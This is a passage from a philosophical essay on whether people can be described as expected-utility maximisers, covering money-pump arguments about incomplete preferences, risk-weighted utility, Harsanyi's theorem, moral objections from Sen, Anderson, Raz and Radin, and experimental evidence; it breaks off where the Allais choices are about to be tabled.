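None of these sums is large enough to make her prefer either job to the other, so she might choose either option at step 4. Declining S at step 3 risks getting S for a £100 fee and can't lead to anything she prefers to S, so if she is cautious, she will accept S. This makes step 2 a choice between M with £300 and S, and again she might take either. Declining at step 1 therefore risks M with £300 and can't lead to anything she prefers to M with £400. If she is cautious, she will accept the £400, although she could have kept the full £500 by declining every time.

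Gustafsson lists ten assumptions behind this argument. One is that if a gap between two options remains when one of them is made slightly worse, it also remains when the other is made slightly worse instead. The argument relies more on another, which he calls decision-tree separability. Under this assumption, what a person may rationally choose depends only on the options still open to her.

He also answers the objection that completeness is impossible to satisfy because nobody has an opinion about every pair of options. In his view, a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. Similarly, a pocket calculator can add any two numbers without having stored their sum. So completeness requires that the nurse would rank a job in Norway above, below or level with S if she considered it, not that she has already considered it.

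### The small-improvement argument

She may have considered S and M for months and still not rank them. A defender of completeness can say that she must then be indifferent. But if she were, adding £500 to M would make her prefer M. If she is still torn after the recruiter adds the £500, she was not indifferent. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, used this resistance to small improvements as the mark of incommensurable options.

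*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) reconstructs the philosopher Ruth Chang's version of the argument, which concerns dessert. A diner tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream would improve the pie, but she still wouldn't find it tastier than the sorbet. If the two had been equally tasty to her, adding the cream would have made the pie tastier than the sorbet. So the pie is not tastier than the sorbet, less tasty, or equally tasty.

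Perhaps one option is better and the chooser doesn't know which. That is plausible for the nurse, who can't foresee how long her parent will live or whether she will like the city. Chang picked the dessert example to rule out this explanation, since the diner has tried both and is the authority on how they taste to her. Broome has suggested instead that comparisons like these are vague. If so, there may be no sharp point at which extra pay makes the faraway job better, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Vagueness would weaken the claim that a determinate gap exists, but it wouldn't provide the exact number that a utility function needs.

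A defender might also insist that the nurse is indifferent between S and M, and between S and M plus £500, but prefers M plus £500 to M. Her preferences would then be complete but not transitive. Gustafsson discusses a similar case, in which a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. No utility function fits such a pattern either, so saving completeness this way doesn't help the utility view.

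Chang concludes that two options can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Options on a par are comparable, although neither is better and they aren't equal. She denies that such choices are hard because the options lack a common unit, since nobody has a unit for both watching television and falling in love, yet few people would struggle to choose between them. When a person's reasons leave two options on a par, Chang thinks the person can create a new reason by committing to one of them. The nurse could make herself someone who stays with her parent, which would give her a reason to stay that she lacked before. If so, a utility function fitted to her choice would wrongly represent her commitment as a ranking she already had.

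These cases make gaps in preferences look reasonable in themselves, but the recruiter's offers make them look harmful. Which consideration should carry more weight depends on whether someone can keep the gaps without being harmed by them.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that an agent can fail to maximise expected utility without being liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. Writers on AI safety often claim that theorems show otherwise. Thornley goes through the theorems they cite and finds none that does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. Dutch book arguments, in which someone accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money, restrict a person's beliefs about probabilities but not her preferences. The complete class theorem does concern inferior strategies, but it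 assumes completeness and transitivity.

A commenter replied with a small theorem: if an agent has a price for switching between any two situations, and no series of switches can extract money from it, then its preferences are not circular. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that it establishes only the absence of circular preferences. The commenter himself noted that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. The two largely agreed about the mathematics, and their remaining dispute was mostly over whether earlier writers had made an error or had left an assumption unstated.

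The remaining arguments are money pumps, and their premises are disputable. Thornley answers them with a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. If the nurse gives up M plus £500 for S, then under this policy she refuses plain M afterwards. Since she doesn't prefer M to S, she loses nothing by refusing. The policy also blocks the four-step version. Having turned down S at step 3, she won't pay a fee for S at step 4, so she can decline everything and keep the £500.

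Thornley also proves that the policy never forces a person to act against a preference if she knows which offers are coming, thinks ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the nurse gives up an option X. Since she thinks ahead, she can still reach at least one outcome that isn't worse than X. The policy forbids only outcomes worse than X, so it permits this one. It could make her act against a preference only if she preferred some forbidden outcome to every permitted one. But the forbidden outcome is worse than X, so by transitivity every permitted outcome would be worse than X too, which contradicts the fact that one of them isn't.

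Gustafsson had already considered a similar proposal, that people should stick to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. He objects that nothing makes it irrational to depart. At step 4 the nurse can no longer have S for free. She could have a moment ago, but that is a sunk cost, and she has no preference among the options that remain. Suppose a colleague with the same preferences faces the same final choice but never had the earlier offers. The policy permits the colleague to take S for a fee but forbids the nurse to do so, and Gustafsson doesn't see why their histories should matter.

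The objection shows that the nurse's preferences alone don't protect her, but not that she needs to change them. When her preferences leave two options open, she has to decide some other way, and relying on her earlier choices is better than flipping a coin because it guarantees that she won't end up paying for nothing. The academic, by contrast, could hold out for A only by choosing against what he wanted. Gustafsson's conclusion follows if rational preferences must protect people without any help from memory, but people with gaps in their preferences have good reason to reject that assumption.

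Another worry about gaps involves chance. Suppose again that the nurse prefers one option to another only when u₁, which gives more weight to her parent, and u₂, which gives more weight to money, both rank it higher. Tomorrow a coin toss will decide which offer she gets. On heads she will hold S and can switch to W, the faraway job with frequent paid trips home. On tails she will hold M and can switch to S⁺, the nearby job with a small raise.

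| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Heads: keep S | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Heads: switch to W | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Tails: keep M | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Tails: switch to S⁺ | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Average if she keeps both times | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Average if she switches both times | 0.70 | 0.675 |

Whichever way the coin lands, she has no preference between keeping and switching, so she might keep what she has, and Thornley's policy allows it. But before the toss, both functions rank the plan of switching above the plan of keeping. If she habitually keeps what she has when she has no preference, she follows a plan that she considers worse than switching.

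Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, reports that John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that preferential gaps make agents play strictly dominated strategies. He disputes this and offers theorems to show that agents with incomplete preferences can be invulnerable. The nurse, for example, can avoid such strategies by comparing whole plans before the toss, choosing one that no other plan beats, and keeping to it. Her choices that day might then look the same as those of someone maximising a single utility function. An observer could tell the difference by slightly improving one of the unbeaten plans and finding that she was still free to choose another.

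If rational preferences can have gaps, the money-pump case for the remaining axioms is also much weaker, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. He describes the one for continuity as only almost a money-pump argument.

### Whether a choice needs a most preferred option

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book on the design of safe AI systems, defends completeness and transitivity without mentioning exploitation. He argues that an agent whose preferences have gaps may have no way to decide between two actions, and that an agent whose preferences run in a circle may find no action it prefers to all the others. He concludes that an agent must satisfy both axioms to be able to choose at all.

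This is true of some circles. If the academic must pick one of the three contracts, he prefers another to whichever he picks. But it isn't true of gaps. A person can follow the rule of choosing any option to which she prefers no available alternative. If there are finitely many options and her preferences contain no circles, at least one option always qualifies. To find one, she can start with any option and keep moving to one she prefers until there is none. She can never return to an option she has left, since that would complete a circle, so she must eventually stop.

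Suppose the nurse can choose between S, M, and F, the faraway job at her current pay. She ranks F below both S and M but has no preference between S and M. The rule excludes F and leaves her free to take either of the others. If the hospital near her parent then matches the faraway salary, she prefers that job to all three, even though S and M are still unranked. So she can have a most preferred option even when her preferences are incomplete.

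Hibbard is right that incomplete preferences may not narrow the options to one. Complete preferences may not either, when two options tie for first place, and people don't find that paralysing. Over a series of choices, though, someone whose top options are exactly level can pick carelessly each time and never end up worse off, whereas a nurse with incomplete preferences who picks carelessly can lose £500.

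Hibbard describes a gap in someone's preferences as "don't know", and gives the example of a voter who has learned nothing about either candidate. That description fits the voter, who could close the gap by reading about the candidates, but it doesn't fit Chang's diner, who has tasted both desserts. Hibbard also warns that if people don't give powerful AI systems a complete set of preferences, some non-human process will settle whatever they left open. This gives people a reason to decide before a machine does, but they can do so without believing that the option they choose was better all along.

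### How much weight to give to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak accepts that rational preferences are complete and transitive, but rejects independence. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013) she argues that expected utility theory leaves out features of a gamble that belong to no single outcome but that people may reasonably care about, such as how bad the worst case is and how widely the outcomes are spread. Two people can agree about every outcome and every probability while one cares more about a guaranteed minimum. Buchak thinks rationality doesn't settle how much this should matter.

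Her formula starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For a gamble that yields y with probability p and the worse outcome x otherwise, the value is

u(x) + r(p) × (u(y) − u(x)).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%, so the person is cautious.

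Suppose a woman values every pound equally, so her utility is the number of pounds, and she gives a chance of p the weight p². A raffle will draw one of ten numbers. She considers two versions of the raffle, each with a choice between a safe ticket and a risky one.

| | Numbers 1–4 | Number 5 | Numbers 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version one, safe | £500 | £500 | £500 |
| Version one, risky | £800 | £0 | £500 |
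| Version two, safe | £500 | £500 | £0 |
| Version two, risky | £800 | £0 | £0 |

In version one, the safe ticket is worth 500. The risky ticket gives a 90% chance of at least £500 and a 40% chance of £300 more, so it is worth 0.81 × 500 + 0.16 × 300 = 453. She therefore takes the safe one. In version two, the safe ticket is worth 0.25 × 500 = 125 and the risky one is worth 0.16 × 800 = 128, so she takes the risky one.

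No expected-utility function fits both choices. In each version, the two tickets pay the same as each other on numbers 6 to 10, so independence requires her to ignore those numbers, and the remaining comparison is the same in both versions. Buchak finds the switch reasonable because the safe ticket guarantees her £500 only in version one. Bernoulli explained caution by arguing that extra money matters less to people the more they have. That doesn't apply to this woman, because each extra pound matters equally to her and she still values the guarantee.

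The standard reply is another money pump. Suppose she holds the safe ticket in version one, and the organiser will announce whether the number is 5 or lower before revealing it. If it is, she may exchange her ticket for the risky one. She would do so, because the exchange would give her an 80% chance of £800, worth 0.64 × 800 = 512 to her, instead of a certain £500. She can see this in advance, so her safe ticket is worth only 453 to her, the same as the risky one. Before the announcement, the organiser offers to remove the option to exchange for £20. She pays, because she prefers the certain £480 this leaves her with. Yet she could have had a certain £500 by paying nothing and keeping her ticket.

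She could avoid the loss by deciding at the outset to keep the ticket whatever the organiser announces. Gustafsson cites Buchak among the writers who discuss following a plan against one's later preference, and he rejects the approach for the reason he gave in the academic's case. His reply is stronger here than it was against gaps, because to carry out her plan the woman must either turn down an exchange she wants at the time or keep caring about numbers the organiser has already ruled out. The nurse can follow Thornley's policy without doing either.

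Even if Buchak is right, people could still have utility functions. Her formula uses a utility for every outcome and gives every gamble a single number. It adds a second function for the person's attitude to risk, so she disputes the rule for combining utilities.

### From preferences to the good

The utility view also makes an ethical claim, and its best support is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and that the moral ranking of those lotteries satisfies them too. He also assumed that whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the moral ranking puts them level. It follows that the moral ranking maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utilities:

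W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + c.

If the moral ranking also favours any lottery that someone prefers and nobody opposes, the weights a₁, a₂ and so on are all positive. Someone with gaps in her preferences has no single utility function u to include in the sum, so this form of the theorem doesn't cover her.

For example, suppose two children each have a utility of 1 for a whole cake, 0.5 for half and 0 for none. Both are indifferent between splitting the cake equally and tossing a coin for all of it, so the moral ranking must rank the two options equally. Since that ranking also follows expected utility, the moral value of splitting the cake must be halfway between the value of giving it all to the first child and that of giving it all to the second. Applying the same reasoning to other odds and other shares shows that moral value rises in proportion to each child's utility, so it is a weighted sum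 of their utilities. Anyone who thinks splitting the cake is better than the coin toss because it leaves the children equal must reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

The economist Peter Diamond questioned the assumption that the moral ranking obeys independence. In a variant by Mark Machina that Gustafsson discusses, a mother has a treat she can't divide. She doesn't mind which of her children, Abigail or Benjamin, gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. Under expected utility theory, a toss between two equally good outcomes is no better than either. Gustafsson replies that Abigail getting the treat unfairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it fairly. The mother cares about fairness, so there is a real reason to distinguish these outcomes. But if the children care only about who gets the treat, the mother now prefers one outcome to another when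 both children are indifferent between them, which violates Harsanyi's assumption about unanimous indifference.

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism. That inference requires each person's expected-utility numbers to measure how well off she is. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorem doesn't show that they do, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. The theorem shows only that if we represent people's preferences with expected-utility functions, the moral ranking will be a weighted sum of those functions. As Arrow's squared scale illustrates, the same preferences have other representations, and the axioms don't determine which one measures wellbeing.

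To illustrate the objection, suppose that wellbeing can be measured in units and that each person's expected-utility number is the square root of her wellbeing. She would then be indifferent between 25 units for certain and an even chance of 100 or none. Now suppose that in one society one person has 100 units and another has none, while in a second society both have 36. A utilitarian prefers the first because it has more total wellbeing, 100 units against 72. But the expected-utility numbers add up to 10 in the first society and 12 in the second, so with equal weights the moral ranking that satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions puts the second higher. The theorem is therefore compatible with a moral view that gives some priority to the worse off.

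To close the gap, Broome restated the theorem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) in terms of what is better for each person instead of what each person prefers, and cautiously defended the idea that expected-utility numbers measure amounts of good. He argued that "twice as much good" has no clear meaning until we say how one good weighs against another, and that weighing goods across uncertain outcomes is one way to give it a meaning. On this reading, if a guaranteed hour of pleasure is better for someone than an even chance of two hours or none, the second hour adds less to her good than the first. The correct measure of good in the example would be the square root of the 100 units, which is 10.

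The dispute depends on whether a person's wellbeing has an amount that is independent of how it should weigh against other prospects under risk. Sen and Weymark's objection assumes that it does, in which case Harsanyi's assumptions don't lead to utilitarianism. If it doesn't, the assumptions do lead to utilitarianism once something fixes the weights between people, but this conclusion is weaker than it seems. Someone who favours the society with 36 units each because it helps the worse off would then hold the same view, in different words, as someone who favours it because extra units add less and less good.

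## Moral argument: whether it is wrong to describe people as utility maximisers

The moral objection is that it is wrong to see a person as a maximiser of any utility number. This is more basic than the dispute between Harsanyi and his critics, which is about what those numbers measure. Amartya Sen, Elizabeth Anderson, Joseph Raz and the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin each give an argument that supports the objection. Their premises differ, so a reply to one often does not answer the others. They were also writing about larger subjects, such as economics, markets and freedom, and some of what they say counts against selling things rather than against describing people as maximisers.

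If a utility function correctly predicted every choice the nurse will ever make, any objection that no longer applied would have been about accuracy rather than morality.

### Acting against one's own preference

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest. He didn't think this was true of people in general, and called the real man of his century "for the most part an impure egoist". In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) asks why economists have kept such an unrealistic view of people. Part of his answer is that economists can make the view true by definition, by fitting a utility function to whatever a person chooses. Anyone who chooses consistently then seems to maximise her own utility, even "a raving altruist or a class conscious militant".

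Sen thinks this definition hides the difference between sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you sick, you feel sympathy for the victims. If it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Sen calls acting on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because you are pleased at other people's pleasure and pained by their pain, so helping them can also make you feel better. Acting on a commitment may bring no such benefit.

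Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, shows how Sen refined the idea of commitment. Sen first defined it as choosing an act that you believe will leave you worse off than some available alternative. He then widened the definition to include acts that happen to be best for you, as long as you would have chosen them even if you had expected them not to be. If the nurse would keep her promise to stay even if she expected to be happier in the city, she stays out of commitment. Peacock concludes that whether a choice is a commitment depends on the reason for it, not on its effect on the chooser's welfare.

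Sen illustrates the difference with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this was unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and he says the small one. The second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. The reply would be fair if the first boy had been willing to take the small apple because he enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one. But he is upset, so he probably wanted the large one and would have taken the small one out of politeness. An economist who watched him take the small apple would have wrongly inferred that he preferred it.

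Sen objects that economists use one preference ordering for too many purposes. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he says the ordering is supposed to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, sum up what she thinks should happen and describe what she does. These can differ when she acts on a commitment. Sen writes that someone who had no use for the distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". *Rational Fools* proposes replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. The nurse might have one ranking of jobs by her own comfort and another by what she owes her parent, and she might rank acting on the second above acting on the first.

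Minkler (1997), in *The Problem with Utility*, makes this objection more clearly moral. He writes that if utility theory is right and he gives you five dollars, he does so to satisfy his own preferences, and you are "merely an instrument" to him. This is true even if his preferences are about your welfare, because on this account he still helps you in order to increase his own utility.

Becker answered the charge of selfishness in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Behavior* (1993), by saying that his approach doesn't assume people are selfish. They maximise welfare as they conceive of it, and they can be altruistic, loyal or spiteful. Other economists make no claims about motives. Hodgson quotes several of them in *Altruism and morality*, including Gintis and Dirk Helbing, who wrote that the rationality assumption doesn't suggest that a person is "trying" to maximise anything.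 On that reading Minkler's charge fails, because a function that gives a higher number to the world in which you have the five dollars implies nothing about the giver's motive.

Becker's wording is harder to defend, because he says that people maximise welfare. According to Peacock, Sen thinks Becker treats concern for others as part of a broad self-interest, so that another person's wellbeing matters to us only as far as it affects our own utility. Hodgson objects that this changes the meaning of altruism, which has long included making oneself worse off to help others. He cites experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson designed to separate altruistic motives from self-serving ones. When people felt strong empathy, the evidence didn't support the self-serving explanations.

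A defender can answer Minkler and Hodgson by dropping the word "welfare" and saying only that the function represents choices. But the defender then concedes Sen's point, because the function no longer shows how well the nurse's life is going.

### Adding a term for doing what is right

Another reply is to include morality in the utility function. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) reviews why economists began to do this. By the 1990s they had functions in which people care about other people's money as well as their own, but people in experiments made choices that no function of money could explain.

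In one experiment, a version of the ultimatum game, players had ten units of money to divide. Responders were more likely to accept two units, with eight for the proposer, when the proposer's only alternative was to keep all ten than when it was an equal split. Accepting and rejecting had the same monetary results in both cases. In another game, a player could tell a lie that would benefit both players equally. Every model based on concern for payoffs predicts that everyone will lie, but a significant proportion of people told the truth.

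Capraro and Perc think the best explanation is that people want to follow their personal norms (their own standards of right and wrong), which differ from their beliefs about what others approve of. In one study, people dividing money received advice from third parties about what others would consider appropriate. The advice made them more generous only when their choices were public. In another, people who first stated what they personally thought was right gave more, and the effect carried over to a second game.

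A simple function of this kind is

u = own money + γ × rightness,

where γ measures how much the person cares about doing what she thinks is right. Suppose a lie would give each player £10 and the truth would give each £8. If telling the truth has a rightness of 1, lying has a rightness of 0 and γ is 3, then the truth scores 11 and the lie scores 10, so she tells the truth. If the lie paid each of them £12, she would tell it.

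So this function puts a price of £3 on her honesty, as an objector fears, but not every moral function needs to do so. Minkler proposes a "commitment function" that operates before the utility function. Suppose the nurse earns £2,000 a month and has promised her parent £300. She sets the £300 aside, then spends the other £1,700 according to her preferences. Minkler points out that an ordinary utility function could produce the same budget if it gave enough weight to her parent's income. The difference is that his nurse gives the money because of her commitment, and would do so even if it left her preferences less satisfied.

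If her pay fell to £600, a function like the one for honesty might reduce the gift, while Minkler's rule would not. A defender could then choose a different utility function that ranks every month in which she keeps her promise above every month in which she breaks it. That function would match her behaviour again, but it would still not show whether she paid because she wanted to or because she had promised.

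Sen's objection therefore still applies, in a limited form, even when the utility function is perfectly accurate. The function can include choices made out of commitment, so using one to predict what the nurse will do isn't wrong. But an official who took her staying as proof that staying was good for her would be making the mistake Sen describes, and might cut support for carers as a result.

### Love, respect and use

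Anderson's objection in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) would apply even to a person with no commitments. She argues that goods differ in how we should value them, as well as in how much. We use a tool, appreciate a painting, respect a stranger and love a parent, and each involves different feelings and ways of thinking and acting. If a man cared for his father as he cared for his car, he might pay for the best care but intend to replace him if a better father became available. Even if he valued his father highly, he would be valuing him in the wrong way.

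A utility function records only which option ranks higher and, if it is cardinal, how large the gaps are. So if Anderson is right, someone who thinks about the nurse's parent and salary only through such a function misses the difference between loving the parent and using the salary. The moral conclusion also needs the premise that we owe it to people to value them in the right way, which most people would accept about their own parents.

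The natural reply is that ranking two things doesn't require valuing them in the same way. In *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law*, Cass Sunstein distinguishes the claim that we value things in ways that don't reduce to one larger value from the related claim that no single metric can measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes two meanings of "incommensurable". Some writers apply the word to things we can rank without being able to say how much better one is. For example, someone may clearly prefer oatmeal to cereal but be unable to say by how much. Others reserve it for things we can't even rank.

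The nurse can love her parent, find her salary useful and still rank staying above leaving. Assigning these options the numbers 2 and 1 records only that ranking. It doesn't set a price, which is an amount of money for which somebody would give something up. This reply is weaker for a cardinal function that covers many combinations of pay and time with her parent, because such a function usually implies a rate at which she would trade one for the other. But Anderson doesn't need to deny that people make such trade-offs, since a daughter can work an extra Saturday instead of visiting her father and still love him.

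Anderson's argument is more convincing against people who treat the rate as if it measured everything that matters. Much of her book concerns cost-benefit analysis, in which officials estimate the value of saving a life partly from the extra wages that workers accept for dangerous jobs. She objects that workers may take such jobs because they feel responsible for supporting their families, not because they put a low value on their own lives. In that case, the officials would have misunderstood the workers even if the wage figures were accurate.

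Anderson's objection applies even to a perfectly accurate utility function, because it isn't about predicting choices. But it doesn't follow that describing people with such a function is wrong. A patient's weight also leaves out everything that makes her worth caring about, and a doctor does her no wrong by writing it down. The doctor would wrong her by treating her as if nothing else mattered. A utility function makes this more tempting than a weight does, because people often present it as a summary of what someone values.

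### Refusing to sell a friend

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz observes that many people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Yet some of the same people accept jobs that take them away for just as long, partly for the pay. He argues that refusing such exchanges, and believing that companionship and money are not comparable, is part of being a spouse or a friend. In his view, someone who thought a friendship was worth a certain sum would be incapable of having friends. If he is right, a utility function that compares friendship with money describes a person who has no friends. This argument is separate from his test of whether a small improvement breaks a tie.

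Chang opens *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (2001) with a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. She separates whether a friend must refuse from whether the friendship and the money are comparable. Raz's answer to the first question doesn't settle the second, since a person might refuse because she thinks the friendship is much better than the money. Chang argues that Raz and others have mistaken an "emphatic" kind of comparability for incommensurability.

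Her view fits the refusal better, because if the friendship and the money were incomparable, it would be hard to explain why taking the money seems like a mistake. The nurse who has no preference between two jobs can take either without making a mistake, but a person who sold Eve's friendship for a million dollars would have done something terrible. *What money can't buy* also rejects Raz's argument, on the ground that we always compare things for some reason, and that reason supplies the standard of comparison. If so, an indignant friend may be objecting to the reason for the billionaire's question, even though the question has an answer.

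A utility function can represent someone who would refuse any sum, just as one could rank a minute with the nurse's parent above any salary. Suppose the friendship adds 2 to her utility and x dollars add x / (x + 1), which is always less than 1. Oddly, if she maximises expected utility and starts with nothing, she would accept a million dollars even at a risk of losing Eve just below one half, because the million adds almost 1. A higher value for the friendship lowers the risk she would accept, but only an infinite value would make her refuse at every risk. People accept some risk to their friendships when they move for work, so a finite value may be enough to represent most of them.

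The function can also treat a month away for work and a month away at a stranger's request as different outcomes, and give the second a much lower number. This is reasonable, because the spouse would learn something from a person's leaving at a stranger's request that they wouldn't learn from a work trip. But the function can't show that the person refused without considering the price. For Raz, that is a loss, because he thinks that not seeing a friendship as comparable with money is part of the friendship. His complaint holds even if the function represents every preference correctly, but it applies to a friend who sees the friendship as comparable with money, and much less to an economist who records the refusal.

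In *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015), the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply to people who oppose markets in certain things because of what those markets express. They challenge the idea that buying and selling have a fixed meaning by pointing out that the meaning of money varies between societies. Among the Merina of Madagascar, for example, a husband's gift of money to his wife after sex is a sign of respect. They argue that if a useful market offends people only because of a local convention, that is a reason to revise the convention.

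This counts against the claim that paying for something must express contempt for it. It doesn't help the friend who takes the billionaire's money, because Eve lives under the present convention and would be hurt. It also doesn't answer Raz's claim about what friendship consists of. But it matters for the moral objection, because numbers in a utility function have an even less fixed meaning than money. An economist who assigns the nurse's parent a utility of 0.7 hasn't offered anyone a deal, and neither the nurse nor her parent need take the number as an insult.

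### Speaking of people as owners of goods

Radin (1987), in *Market-Inalienability*, argues that talking about something as though it were for sale does harm even if nobody buys or sells it. She calls such talk "market rhetoric". She counts something as a commodity if people buy and sell it but also, in a broader sense, if they only think and talk about it in this way.

Radin's main example comes from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who wrote that preventing rape is essential to protecting the marriage market and property rights in women's persons. Radin grants that someone who reasons this way could still conclude that rape should be a crime, though he might underestimate the harm to victims. She thinks something would be wrong even if he got the costs right, because weighing costs against benefits assumes that rape benefits rapists, and only an inferior view of human life would call that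 a benefit.

Radin's more general argument concerns fungible things, such as banknotes, which money can replace without any loss to their owner. She argues that a person's bodily integrity, love, politics and moral commitments are not fungible, because they are part of who that person is. Describing them as goods she owns treats them as separable from her, which makes their loss easier to accept. It also comes close to putting a price on the person herself. Radin adds that there is no sharp line between words and facts, because the terms in which people think about their lives help to shape those lives. She concludes that market rhetoric must not become the only way people talk about human affairs.

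However, she doesn't want to abolish markets, and she thinks that in an unequal society, allowing limited sales of something can be better than forbidding them. In an interview for The Hedgehog Review's *The Commodification of Everything* (2003), she said that nonmarket aspects of life pervade even market transactions, and that economists' rhetoric distorts our picture of ourselves by ignoring them.

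Several related arguments apply only to markets. *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*, a later article by Radin, discusses the view that some sales are wrong because they are "desperate exchanges". If a poor man sells a kidney because he has no other way to pay his rent, the wrong lies in the circumstances of the sale, not in describing his preferences. Harvard's *Economic Analysis Leads to Commodification*, a teaching page on legal theory, calls the method of economic analysts of law pernicious to the extent that they argue for putting more things on the market. But an economist can also use a utility function to argue for a ban on kidney sales.

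Much of what Radin says about fungibility doesn't apply to utility functions either. Suppose the faraway job paid so much that the nurse ranked it level with staying near her parent. A utility function would assign both options the same number. But if she took the job, she would still miss her parent, despite the money. She can be indifferent between the two options and still lose something irreplaceable whichever one she takes.

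The remaining argument is Radin's claim that talking about people in this way changes them. Arrow reviewed her later book, *Contested Commodities*, in *Invaluable Goods* (1997). He places her thesis in a long tradition but argues that the effect of discourse on behaviour "is not empirically clear". He also doubts that the state is better than individuals at deciding which goods are too personal to sell, and warns that acting on the idea that talk can threaten deep values could restrict people's freedom.

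### Whether the description changes people

The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) followed ten centres for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for coming more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents at these centres about doubled, and it stayed there when the centres dropped the fine after week 16. Lateness changed little in the four centres that never had a fine.

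One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to arrive on time, and the fine turned the teachers' extra time into a service they could buy. This supports the idea that a price can displace a sense of obligation, which may not return when the price is removed. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered that parents may not have known what the centre would do to people who were often late, and may have inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. In that case, their attitude to the teachers need not have changed.

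In either case, the centres introduced a real charge rather than just describing the parents differently, so the study is evidence about markets and only indirectly about utility functions.

Experiments that change only the wording are more relevant to Radin's claim. In *The Name of the Game*, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had people play a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With the same payoffs, about two thirds cooperated when the experimenters called it the Community Game, and about one third when they called it the Wall Street Game. Capraro and Perc write that morally loaded instructions similarly change how much people give in games where one person divides money with another, and that changes in what people personally think is right can explain the effect.

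So a market label can make people behave more selfishly in a particular game. Radin's claim is about lasting changes in how people see themselves, which a single game can't test. A label may also work by changing how players expect others to act, without changing the players' own values.

Studies of economics students are a better test of lasting effects, because these students spend years learning to model people as maximisers. Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, gave people money that they could keep or contribute to a group fund. Economics graduate students contributed about 20 per cent of their money, while other participants contributed about 49 per cent. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, found that in a game like the one above, economics majors defected about 60 per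 cent of the time and other students about 39 per cent.

These comparisons can't show whether economics makes students less cooperative or whether less cooperative people choose economics. In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (2003), Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier used records from the University of Zurich to compare students' giving before and after they had studied economics. Students there decide every semester whether to give to two social funds. Frey and Meier found that economics education didn't make people act more selfishly and attributed the difference between students to selection.

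Later studies have mixed results, but they give little support for a large effect. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose's *Selection or Indoctrination* (2011) tracked donations by students at the University of Washington. Economics majors gave less than other students, but their economics courses didn't explain the difference. Students in other subjects did give less after taking economics courses. The courses may not have changed the majors' giving because they already knew economic ideas or agreed with them. Daniele Girardi and colleagues' *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?* (2021) surveyed students before and after a semester of microeconomics and compared them with students in another course. It found little effect on how selfish the students were or how selfish they expected others to be.

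Even a clear effect of economics courses would not show that utility functions were the cause. Students on these courses also learn about profit, competition and free riding, and in many of the examples, people care only about their own consumption. To test the effect of utility functions, researchers would have to compare students taught with selfish examples to students taught with functions like the nurse's, which include a parent's comfort and a promise. The existing studies don't make this comparison.

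The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Radin's premise. Prices and market labels can change what people do in particular settings, but there is little sign that years of hearing people described as maximisers make students selfish. If the stronger version were true, even a perfectly accurate utility function would not answer her objection. People who had learned to see themselves as maximisers might become easier to describe with such a function, so its accuracy would be a sign of the harm.

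## Laboratory experiments: whether people's choices obey the axioms

Experiments can test whether a utility function fits someone's choices, though most of the moral arguments would hold even if the fit were perfect. An experimenter fixes the options in advance, asks each person several related questions and checks the answers against one axiom at a time.

### A certain 2,400

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices designed to make people break the independence axiom. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a version with smaller prizes in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 72 people to imagine facing the choices below. The prizes are in Israeli pounds, and a typical family at the time earned about 3,000 a month.

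| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
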